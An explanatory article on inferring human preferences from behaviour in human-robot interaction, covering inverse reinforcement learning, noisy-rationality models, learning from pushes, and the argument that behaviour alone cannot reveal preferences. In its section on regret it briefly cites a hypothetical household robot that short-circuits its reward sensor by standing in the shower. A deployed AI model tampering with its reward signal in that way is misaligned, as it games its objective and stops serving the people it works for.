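# Inferring what people want from their behaviour in human-robot interaction

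## What the robot observes, what it infers and where assumptions enter

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they do. A robot that helps people has to know what they want, and designers cannot list every preference in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot whose designer may not know how the owner would like it to treat the things in the home. The robot can learn some of this by watching the owner. But cameras and joint sensors record only movements, and a movement is evidence of a preference only under some assumption about how the two are connected. Researchers disagree about how much they have to assume, and about which assumptions data could replace.

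Suppose a person carries a cup of coffee across a kitchen table. A laptop sits open in the direct path, and the person carries the cup around it rather than over it. A robot arm has a recording of the movement and must learn from it how to carry cups. Bobu and colleagues used a similar scene, in which an arm moved cups from a shelf to a kitchen table with a laptop nearby. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a coffee mug, a table, a laptop and a person.

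The recorded path fits several explanations, although most onlookers would conclude that the person did not want coffee on the keyboard. Hwang and colleagues point out that from one such demonstration (a record of a person doing the task), a robot could infer that it should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or move in curves.

A robot could avoid the problem by copying the path, but the copy would be useless once the laptop was moved. A learned preference can carry over to new situations. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) gives the example of a person pushing a robot closer to a table. If the robot has learned the preference behind the push, it will also move closer to a second table. Researchers call this kind of learning inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the field to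 a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

### The cup as a decision problem

Researchers in this field usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The states are the situations that can arise. Hwang and colleagues describe each state with 19 numbers, which give the position and orientation of the robot's gripper and the positions of the table, laptop and person. The actions are the movements the arm can make next. The transition probabilities describe where each movement is likely to leave the arm and the cup. The reward function represents the person's preferences by giving each state and action a number, which is higher the more the person likes it.

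A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state, or with what probability. Its value is the total reward it yields on average, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and a program searches for a high-value policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, observes part of the person's policy in use, and tries to infer the reward function.

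One recorded path gives the robot very little information about what a person wants, so designers often build the reward function from features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the time a movement takes or the distance between cup and laptop. The robot then has to find the weight of each feature. In their simulations, Hwang and colleagues used five features, including the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the mug. A person could want more of each feature, want less of it or ignore it, which already gives 242 different preferences (3⁵ combinations, minus the one where the person ignores every feature).

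The cup example needs only two features, time and whether the cup passes over the laptop. Say the detour takes one unit of time longer than the short path. One candidate reward function, for a person who cares about the laptop, subtracts 1 for the extra time and 3 for passing over the laptop. The detour scores −1 and the short path −3, so the detour is worth 2 more. The other candidate, for a person who cares only about speed, subtracts 1 for the extra time and nothing for the laptop. The detour then scores −1 and the short path 0, so the detour is worth 1 less.

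A person's behaviour depends on both their reward function and how they act on it. Two people who want the same thing may act differently because only one of them thinks ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between reward and behaviour the planner. It is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The robot can't observe the planner or the reward function, so it relies on a human model, which is the designer's assumption about how people act given what they want. This model need not match the person's actual planner.

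### One detour, one Bayesian update

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a 2026 paper on learning from people's comparisons between the outputs of an AI model, calls one human model the standard one. In this model people choose better actions more often, but not always. Such a person is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. In the version of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the person picks one option from a set, with probability

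P(option | reward) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the person takes the best action approaches 1.

With β = 1, a person who cares about the laptop takes the detour with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 0.88. A person who cares only about speed takes it with probability e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.27. Suppose that before watching, the robot gives each of these two possibilities a probability of 0.5. This starting belief is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of what the robot then saw, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

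P(cares about the laptop | detour) = (0.5 × 0.88) ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77.

A single detour moves the robot's estimate from even odds to about three to one. A second detour would raise the probability to 0.91 and a third to 0.97, provided that each trip is a fresh choice. If the person takes the detour out of habit, the later trips add much less evidence and these figures are too high.

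The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore hold the overall size of the weights fixed before they compare values of β. Economists use the same formula, which they call the logit model, but as Rawat and Rust explain, they attribute the randomness to circumstances that the observer cannot see, so the person may be making no mistakes. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the assumption that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. If nothing else is known about the person, the formula gives the probabilities that assume the least beyond that.

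The formula still makes an assumption that can be wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper on the limits of such models, notes that the formula obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. If the table has room for two practically identical detours, the formula counts them as separate options, and the probability that a person who cares only about speed takes a detour rises from 0.27 to 0.42, though the person has not changed.

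A robot can also learn what people want from behaviour other than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to corrections, in which a person changes what the robot is doing, for example by pushing its arm, and to comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two movements. They also apply it to the off switch. If the arm is about to swing a full cup over the laptop, the owner can switch it off or do nothing. Switching it off is evidence that the owner preferred a halted arm to the movement about to happen. Shoes lined up by the door are evidence too, since someone took the trouble to put them there.

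### Where the assumptions enter

The designer supplied everything in the calculation except the detour. These assumptions cover what the person might care about, how wants lead to actions, what the person believed and could have done, and the prior over rewards. Changing any of them changes what the robot infers from the same detour.

The robot's inference depends on which things the designer lists as possible concerns of the person. In the example above, the list contained only the laptop and speed. Suppose a stack of papers also lay under the short path, and the designer added the possibility that the person wants just as much to keep coffee off the papers. With equal priors on all three possibilities, the probability that the person cares about the laptop would be 0.43 instead of 0.77, the same as for the papers. Without the papers on its list, the robot would have assigned their share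 of the probability to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who pushes the arm down because cups should stay close to the table, while the robot has no feature for closeness to the table. They argue that keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this problem, because the robot still only compares its hypotheses with each other and does not check whether any of them is right.

The planner describes how wants become actions. The noisily rational model makes the strong assumption that people depart from the best choice only at random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that many human failings are systematic, and give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats errors as random will infer from years of smoking that the person has a stable preference for it. *Mitigating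 Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* raises the same objection to a fixed β, which cannot represent a bias that pushes every choice in one direction.

People can also attend to some features more carefully than others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone so focused on keeping a coffee cup upright that the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. They give each feature its own β, which represents how carefully the person attends to it. When a feature's β is close to zero, every possible weight on that feature makes the recorded paths equally likely, so the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy to show it. People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person whose estimate of their own reward improves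 over time, but it has to assume that the estimate eventually approaches the truth.

A person's beliefs and options matter even if the planner is faultless. If a lamp that the robot's camera missed was blocking the short path, both kinds of person would have taken the detour, so it leaves the odds at 0.5. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing the cheaper packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer a taste for flashy wrapping and high prices. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot learning from demonstrations never sees the set of options, so the designer has to guess it.

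False beliefs can cause similar errors in inference. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person takes a long way round and ends up at a vegetarian café. The person may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop, or may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studied people who are wrong about what their own actions do. Someone steering the robot arm with a joystick might swing it wide of the laptop just because they misjudged how far it would move. Estimating such mistaken beliefs from behaviour made it possible to infer people's intentions more accurately, both in simulation and in a study with 12 participants.

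The robot's conclusion also depends on the prior. If the designer had initially assumed that only one person in ten worries about laptops, the same detour would have raised the robot's estimate to only 0.27, and it would still have judged that the person more likely cared about speed. Many designers choose a uniform prior, which treats every possibility as equally likely. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, a 2023 study, used one for the weights of a person working in a team with a robot, and named a prior drawn from data as an alternative. Merker and colleagues get part of their prior from a language model, which supplies common-sense expectations about which features people care about in a given task.

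A uniform prior is also an assumption. In the cup example, the detour is the better path whenever the penalty for passing over the laptop is greater than 1. Before the robot has observed anything, a uniform prior on penalties from 0 to 2 makes this 50% likely, while a uniform prior from 0 to 10 makes it 90% likely. Leaving a feature off the list amounts to assigning zero prior probability to the possibility that it matters to the person, and no amount of observation can raise that probability.

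### Two meanings of "without a priori assumptions"

Robotics papers often present a robot as starting without prior knowledge of what its user wants. Usually this means that the designer has not fixed any particular preference in advance, so the robot must find out which one this user has. Hwang and colleagues write that the person's reward function is not known a priori, but they model the person as noisily rational. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) also describe a user's preferences in a simulated kitchen as unknown in advance. But they decided beforehand that those preferences would concern three things (how the robot leaves the cupboards, how many it opens or closes, and the order of its tasks) and would not change over time. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during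 Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes learning a reward model "from scratch", on the assumption that whatever movement the person shows the robot is better than altered versions of it.

Taken strictly, the phrase means that the designer assumes nothing about the person: no list of possible concerns, no planner, no beliefs or options, and no prior. The cup calculation would then be impossible, because 0.88 and 0.27 both depend on a human model. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the planner is unrestricted, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For this reason Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), who tried to assume as little as they could, described their approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* as making minimal assumptions "rather than none at all".

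A robot can therefore do without a priori assumptions in the working sense and still depend on many in the strict sense. Researchers disagree about which of these it can do without. Jeon and colleagues take the view that one fixed model of people, as noisily rational, works for many kinds of behaviour, so the robot only has to learn the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, and that some assumption about the planner or the reward must come from outside the data. Shah and colleagues test the view that the robot should learn the planner too, either from tasks where it already knows the reward or by making the weaker assumption that people are close to optimal. Narcomey and colleagues instead put the structure into the preferences, specifying in advance what people might care about and leaving open where each person stands on it. Merker and colleagues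 have the robot ask when it is still unsure after watching. Others have it watch the same person in many different situations. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this removes one kind of ambiguity, provided the person always acts optimally.

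## Inferring preferences with a fixed model of human choice

The argument for fixing the human model in advance and learning only the reward is that preferences depend too much on the person, the place and the task for anyone to program them beforehand, and that a simple model of choice, though wrong in some ways, is good enough to infer them from behaviour.

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, tested the first claim with one robot that did household chores and another that worked at a grocery checkout. People might want a robot to avoid moving a heavy box over a carton of eggs, for example, or to keep a knife well away from the customer. The researchers argue that such preferences are hard to foresee without knowing where the robot will work, but they programmed some by hand for comparison. They scored each method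 by dividing the experts' rating of its top-ranked movement by their rating of the best movement available. The hand-written rules scored 0.44 on household tasks and 0.57 at the checkout, while a robot that learned from feedback averaged 0.85 and 0.89. At the checkout, the rules scored 0.77 when the robot had to take account of surrounding objects but only 0.33 when it had to take account of a person. Spending more time on the rules might have narrowed the gap.

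It is less clear how much preferences differ between people. Five users each trained the checkout robot, then rated their own results and each other's from 1 to 5. Ratings of their own and others' results differed by 0.6 on average, and two of the five rated the others' results higher. Jain and colleagues concluded that preferences varied "only marginally", though five users are too few to settle it. There is better evidence that preferences vary by place. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) trained a separate model of route preferences for each region, and the models predicted routes less well outside their own regions.

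Stuart Russell gives a more general reason for relying on behaviour in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Nobody can look up a person's preferences, and Russell calls human behaviour the ultimate source of information about them. Even stating a wish is a behaviour. This principle doesn't specify how a robot should interpret behaviour. Researchers who fix the human model in advance usually assume that people are noisily rational, although the field began with a stronger assumption.

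### From perfect choosers to noisy ones

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper assumed that the person acts optimally. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and then following the person's policy. If the person takes action a* in state s, the reward function must satisfy

Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) for every other action a.

The same must hold in every other state. Once the policy and the transition probabilities are known, Q is a weighted sum of rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality and a computer can solve the whole set quickly. In the cup example, the person took the detour, so the penalty for passing over the laptop must be at least as large as the penalty for the extra time. Any two penalties that satisfy this are consistent with that choice, even zero for both, although a person with no preferences would have had no reason to take the detour.

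Ng and Russell therefore had to choose among the rewards that fit. According to Rawat and Rust, they chose the reward under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. The rewards need an upper limit, or the margin could grow indefinitely. If both penalties must lie between 0 and 1, the margin is largest when the laptop penalty is 1 and the time penalty is 0. Those penalties describe a person who doesn't mind the delay, but a single detour is poor evidence of that. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir showed in 2007 that choosing the largest margin amounts to using a prior that favours reward functions with few nonzero rewards.

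In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a method that doesn't need the correct weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its average feature totals, with later features discounted. A robot whose averages match the person's will therefore get the same reward as the person, whatever the weights are. Suppose the person takes the detour on 88 trips out of 100 and moves over the laptop on the other 12. The averages are 0.88 units of extra time and 0.12 passes over the laptop. With the earlier penalties of 1 for the extra time and 3 for the laptop, person and robot both score −1.24 per trip. A robot that knew the penalties would score −1 by always taking the detour, but a robot that matches the averages copies the person's lapses as well as their preferences.

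Those 12 trips also cause a problem for the optimality conditions. Someone who always acts optimally would take both paths only if they valued them equally, so applying the conditions strictly would make the two penalties equal despite the 88 detours. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives, when real demonstrations are noisy and people care about things that the features leave out.

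Their maximum entropy method, published in 2008, makes room for the noise. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. This distribution has the form

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(path)),

where Φ(path) lists the feature totals of the path and θ lists their weights. It is the noisily rational formula applied to whole paths, with β absorbed into the weights. To find the weights, a program starts from a guess and repeatedly moves them in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. That direction, the gradient, is

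average features in the demonstrations − average features that the current weights predict.

In the example of the 100 trips, a negative weight now means that the person dislikes a feature. The weight on extra time is fixed at −1, and the laptop weight starts at 0. These weights predict that the person will pass over the laptop on 73% of trips, but the person actually does so on 12%. The gradient is 0.12 − 0.73 = −0.61, so with a step size of 1 the laptop weight falls to −0.61. The prediction drops to 60%, and the next step takes the weight to −1.09. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches the data, and the weight settles near −3, the value assumed at the outset. If the time weight had also started at 0 and been free to move, the weights would have settled near +1 for time and −1 for the laptop, which fits the 100 trips equally well but describes a person who enjoys delays.

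A real task has too many paths to list, so the program makes two passes for each update. The backward pass starts at the goal and gives every state a value that combines all the ways of going on from there, with better ways counting for more. These values determine how likely the person is to take each action. The forward pass follows those probabilities from the start and adds up the features the person is expected to encounter. The original method needs the transition probabilities and has to go through every state. In tasks where the same action can have different outcomes, it counts the randomness of the world as part of the entropy, which biases it towards risky choices. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices.

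### Taste shocks instead of mistakes

Economists had already derived the same formula, which they call the logit model, in a different way. In John Rust's 1987 model of sequences of choices, which built on Daniel McFadden's work on single choices, each option has a value that the observer can model, plus a "shock" that only the person knows about. The person adds the two and picks the option with the highest total. The shock might be that someone is waiting for the coffee on one trip, or that the person's arm is sore on another.

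The mathematics depends on how the shocks are distributed. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the person chooses option a with probability

exp(Q(a) ÷ σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q ÷ σ) over all the options,

where σ measures how widely the shocks vary. This is the noisily rational formula with β = 1/σ. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models. With σ = 1, the person who cares about the laptop again takes the short path on 12% of trips. Here those are the days when circumstances favoured it, whereas the noisily rational model counts them as errors.

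The equivalence also holds for long sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust show that Ziebart's 2010 method yields the same choice probabilities and the same equation for the value of a state as the economic model. Ziebart's method gives the person a bonus for the entropy of their policy, while the bonus in the economic model is the average benefit of choosing to suit the circumstances. Both bonuses are 0.37 per trip in the cup example. Rawat and Rust find the economic version easier to believe, because it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy.

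A robot cannot tell from choice data alone which explanation is true, but what it should do depends on the answer. If the 12 short trips were mistakes, the robot should always take the detour. If the person had good reasons on those days, always taking the detour leaves them worse off by an average of 0.13 per trip than letting them choose. This loss is small, but it would be larger for someone whose circumstances varied more.

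Economists also have some of the better evidence that a fixed model of choice can predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who fitted such a model to the control group of a field experiment. The model accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group.

### Learning from a push

All these methods learn from a finished record. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues wanted a robot arm to learn during a task. An ordinary arm gives way when someone pushes it and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. The researchers reasoned that people push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

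The arm first works out what whole path the person might have had in mind. It bends its planned path smoothly at the point of the push and treats the result as the intended path. Bajcsy and colleagues then assume that the person is noisily rational and prefers not to make an effort, so that

P(intended path | θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(intended) − λ × the squared distance between the intended and planned paths).

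The number λ says how much the person dislikes effort. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by a sum over every path the person could have intended, which takes too long while the arm is moving. The researchers replace the sum with an approximation around the planned path, and the formula becomes

P(intended path | θ) ≈ exp(θ · [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)] − the effort term).

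The robot also has a prior, which favours weights close to its starting estimate θ₀ and is proportional to exp(−|θ − θ₀|² ÷ 2α). After one push, the most probable weights are those that maximise the product of the two expressions, or equivalently its logarithm. The effort term does not depend on θ and drops out, leaving

θ · [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)] − |θ − θ₀|² ÷ 2α.

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the update:

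new θ = θ₀ + α × [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)].

Each later push adds another such term. If the intended path has more of some feature than the planned path, the weight on that feature goes up, and α sets by how much.

Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a cup close to a laptop. It scores paths on length and closeness to the laptop, each measured from 0 to 1. The weights are −1 for length and 0 for closeness, so only length affects the score. The planned path has length 0.5 and closeness 0.8, and a person's push changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. With α = 1, the length weight rises by 0.2 to −0.8 and the closeness weight falls by 0.5 to −0.5. The pushed path now scores −0.71 and the planned path −0.80, and the arm will also favour other paths that stay clear of the laptop. But the update also reduces the estimated penalty for length, even though the extra length may only have been a side effect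 of the push.

Ziebart's gradient has the same form, with demonstrated features replacing intended ones and predicted features replacing planned ones. Jain and colleagues use the same update with a step size of 1, but they justify it without the noisily rational formula. Their users pick a better movement from a ranked list or shift one point along the path, and never have to show the robot the best movement. The researchers assume only that each piece of feedback closes, on average, at least some fixed fraction of the gap between the robot's movement and the best one.

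On that assumption, Jain and colleagues prove a limit on the robot's average regret, the value it loses by not acting optimally for the user's true reward function. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √(number of rounds), so halving it takes four times as much feedback. The proof also assumes that the user's preferences are a weighted sum of the listed features. When they instead treated every improved movement as the best possible one, the robot scored 0.54 on household tasks and 0.45 at the checkout, against 0.85 and 0.89 with their method.

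Given these derivations, the fixed model seems less fragile than its critics suggest, because two quite different assumptions about people lead to the same update. The designer also doesn't have to know β exactly, since a wrong β only changes the size of each step. But this simple method keeps a single best guess about the weights and doesn't record how unsure the robot is. The robot also never acts to find out more, as it might in an assistance game, where it has to serve a person and only that person knows the reward function.

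### User studies with learning robots

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and an arm with seven joints that carried a cup. The arm started each of three tasks with the wrong weights, so it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table or moved it over a laptop. Each participant attempted every task twice with an arm that learned from their pushes and twice with one that didn't. With the learning arm, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's movements were closer to the desired ones.

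Participants' ratings of the two arms differed even more. On a seven-point scale, they gave the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the ordinary arm 1.7. For being easy to correct, they gave the learning arm 5.1 and the ordinary arm 1.25. They did not find the learning arm any more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode".

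The experimenters chose the goals and showed participants the desired movement beforehand, since they had no way to check a private preference. The study therefore shows that a robot can recover a known goal from a few pushes, but not that it would have found out what the ten participants themselves wanted. The comparison was also easy, because the ordinary arm could not learn anything. The longer paper, *Physical Interaction as Communication*, includes a harder comparison in simulation, with an arm that kept the bend from each push but learned no weights. The arm that learned weights avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the other arm needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

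The same paper also addresses the side effects of a push. In the worked example, the arm changed its weight on path length because the push happened to lengthen the path. One remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most, assuming that people try to fix one thing at a time. The arm would then have lowered the closeness weight to −0.5 and left the length weight at −1. In simulations with a clumsy person, this rule reduced the average number of time steps with corrections from 5.24 to 3.56.

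Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. With the one-feature rule, the arm moved its weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants said they had less to undo. When two weights were wrong at the start, the arm also ended up with more accurate weights under the one-feature rule. When only the weight for height above the table was wrong, the arm kept the cup's tilt closer to the goal with this rule but learned the height less well. People did not push significantly harder or longer with one rule than with the other. Both rules interpret pushes in a fixed way, and neither was better in every task.

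Jain and colleagues let people decide when the robot was good enough. Their five checkout users, all undergraduates, worked through ten tasks. On average, each task took them 5.5 minutes and required about three choices from a ranked list and two physical corrections. Two more users trained the household robot. These small studies suggest that people without expertise in robotics can teach a robot arm fairly quickly, at least when its features cover what they care about.

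### Routes on Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes the largest test of a fixed human model, which involved route choice on roads. The paper treats each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, which gives about 200 million states. It uses 110 million recorded trips to train a reward function with 360 million parameters, then checks how often the highest-reward route exactly matches the one a traveller took.

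Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the learned rewards raised it to 49.6%. The paper reports the rise from 42.8% to 49.6% as a 16% relative improvement. It also reports a 24% relative improvement for mopeds and other two-wheelers, but this comes only from test cities, where matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

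The researchers also compared several human models on car trips in nine test cities. A model in which people always take the best route matched 46.8% of trips when it had the richest reward function. Three models that allowed for noise matched between 49.9% and 50.3%. The best of them assumes that people consider all the options for the next ten steps and only roughly estimate what comes after. Allowing for noise therefore raised the share of trips matched by about three percentage points, while the exact form of the noise made little difference. This is good evidence that a simple model of choice is enough, at least for predicting routes.

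It is less clear whether the rewards represent preferences. Nearly all of the 360 million parameters belong to individual road segments, and about half of the improvement in the test cities came from adding them. Some of these parameters correct mistakes in the map rather than represent preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which never closes. People drove through, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment. The researchers warn that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what people want.

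The trips also came from people navigating with the app, so some of the recorded choices may just reflect what the app suggested. The model learns what is typical of a region, and the researchers leave the preferences of individual travellers to future work.

### Copying behaviour instead

A robot could also skip the inference and copy what people do. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a program is trained on pairs of situations and actions to predict the action from the situation. As Rawat and Rust point out, this requires no assumption that the actions are optimal. Designers also don't have to specify a planner, which could be wrong, or choose among the many reward functions that fit the behaviour. A reward function would probably add little when the task is narrow and rarely changes, and there is a skilled person to copy.

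A robot that copies the person in the cup example also copies the person's mistakes, so it will carry coffee over the laptop on 12% of trips. A robot that infers the penalties can do better than the person by always choosing the detour. However, this advantage applies only to random errors, not to habits like smoking in the case of the smoker who wants to quit.

Small copying errors can also build up. A slight error takes the robot into a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. For behavioural cloning, regret can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the regret. Demonstrators can reduce the problem by showing the robot how to recover from its own errors, but that takes more of their time. Rawat and Rust cite a 2023 study of self-driving cars by Yiren Lu and colleagues, in which adding reinforcement learning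 to imitation led to 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone. This shows a weakness of pure imitation, but not that the added reward has to come from inferred preferences.

A robot that learns from a group may also serve its owner badly. If 60 people out of 100 carry their cups around the laptop and 40 carry them over it, a robot that copies the whole group without knowing who is who will take the detour 60% of the time for everybody, which suits neither kind of person. It needs recordings of its owner, or some other sign of which group the owner belongs to. A robot that learns one reward function from the whole group has the same problem at first, but a push from the owner can shift the function's weights, which affects every path the robot plans afterwards.

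Reward functions are also easier to reuse when the goal changes. The Google researchers could calculate the reward of each road segment once, store it and use an ordinary route-finding program to plan a route to any destination. A copied policy depends on the destination as well as the current road, so the system would have to consult it at every step of every requested route. The researchers judged this too slow for an online service.

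Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) give a more striking example, in which the robot's body changes. They trained simulated four-legged robots by two related methods, then disabled two of each robot's legs. The robot trained only to imitate failed completely. The other method had learned a reward separate from the effects of the robot's original body, so the second robot could use that reward to learn a new way to crawl.

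That separation is not guaranteed. Fu and colleagues' proof that their method achieves it assumes that actions have predictable results and that the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car that learns its reward function from city traffic. If the method has confused what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city but badly in the countryside, just as a car that copied city drivers might.

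## The argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

All the methods described so far use a fixed human model to infer a reward function from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such a model, a robot cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it, however long it watches. They also argued that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when too many explanations fit, does not solve the problem.

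"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" represents a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function, which together produce the policy π = p(R). To make the robot's task as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the robot already knows the whole policy and can predict what the person would do in any situation, so more observation would teach it nothing. The robot only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function, which is like trying to recover two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, 12 and 1, or −3 and −4.

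### Every reward function fits every policy

The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The second half of the theorem, which is just as easy to prove, is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. Watching a person can therefore rule out a planner that could never produce their behaviour, but it cannot rule out any reward function.

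At least three explanations fit the person who carries coffee around the laptop:

| Explanation | Reward for passing over the laptop | Reward for extra time | Detour scores | Short path scores | The person picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants the laptop safe | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | the higher score |
| Perfectly anti-rational, wants the laptop wet | +3 | +1 | +1 | +3 | the lower score |
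| Wants nothing, acts by fixed habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the detour, whatever the scores |

Moving the laptop doesn't help the robot tell the three people apart, because all of them go around it again. The rational person does so to keep it dry. The anti-rational person wants it wet but chooses the worst path for achieving that, which is the same path. The third person follows a habit, which here means a rule for every situation, and that rule also leads around the laptop. Asking doesn't help either, since speaking is also behaviour. The anti-rational person gives whichever answer is least likely to get the laptop wet, and the third person habitually says that laptops should stay dry.

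Most people would reject the second and third explanations at once, but nothing they saw entitles them to. In terms of Bayes' rule, the probability of the policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = the sum over all planners of P(π | R, p) × P(p),

and the robot cannot calculate this without P(p), a prior over planners. Suppose it considers only people who want the laptop safe and people with exactly the opposite reward function, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It also allows for two planners, the noisily rational one with β = 1 and a perverse one with β = −1, which favours worse actions. If it gives the perverse planner a probability of 0.1, one detour raises the probability that the person wants the laptop safe to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.89. But no number of detours can raise it above 0.9, which is just the probability that the designer gave to the normal planner. If the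 designer had given both planners a probability of 0.5, the robot would never learn anything about what the person wants.

Watching someone in more situations can reduce the ambiguity about what they want if they are fully rational, but it doesn't reduce the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

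### How much a robot could lose

A robot that cannot tell which reward function is right might look for a safe compromise. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already proved a limit on how safe such a compromise can be. They studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human behaviour, which they treat as a possibly distorted signal of the true reward function.

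A policy's regret is the reward it loses by not acting optimally. If every reward function is possible, then for any policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have. Researchers call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems.

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mirror image of R is 1 − R. Over t steps, any policy's total under R and its total under the mirror image add up to t. Let M be the highest total that any policy can get under R, m the lowest, and G the robot's own total. The robot's regret under R is M − G. Under the mirror image, the best possible total is t − m and the robot gets t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the reward function with the largest gap between M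 and m gives the theorem.

In the cup example, the detour is worth 2 more than the short path to a person who wants the laptop safe and 2 less to one who wants it wet. A robot that always takes the detour has a regret of either 0 or 2. A robot that tosses a coin has a regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a smaller example, with two states and two reward functions that each reward being in a different state. The best the robot can do is alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable reward under either function.

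This is a worst case over everything that is logically possible, including preferences hardly anyone has, such as wanting a wet keyboard. It doesn't predict how robots will perform. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because allowing every kind of error removes any connection between the signal and the truth. They take it as a reason to specify that connection.

### Why simple explanations do not help

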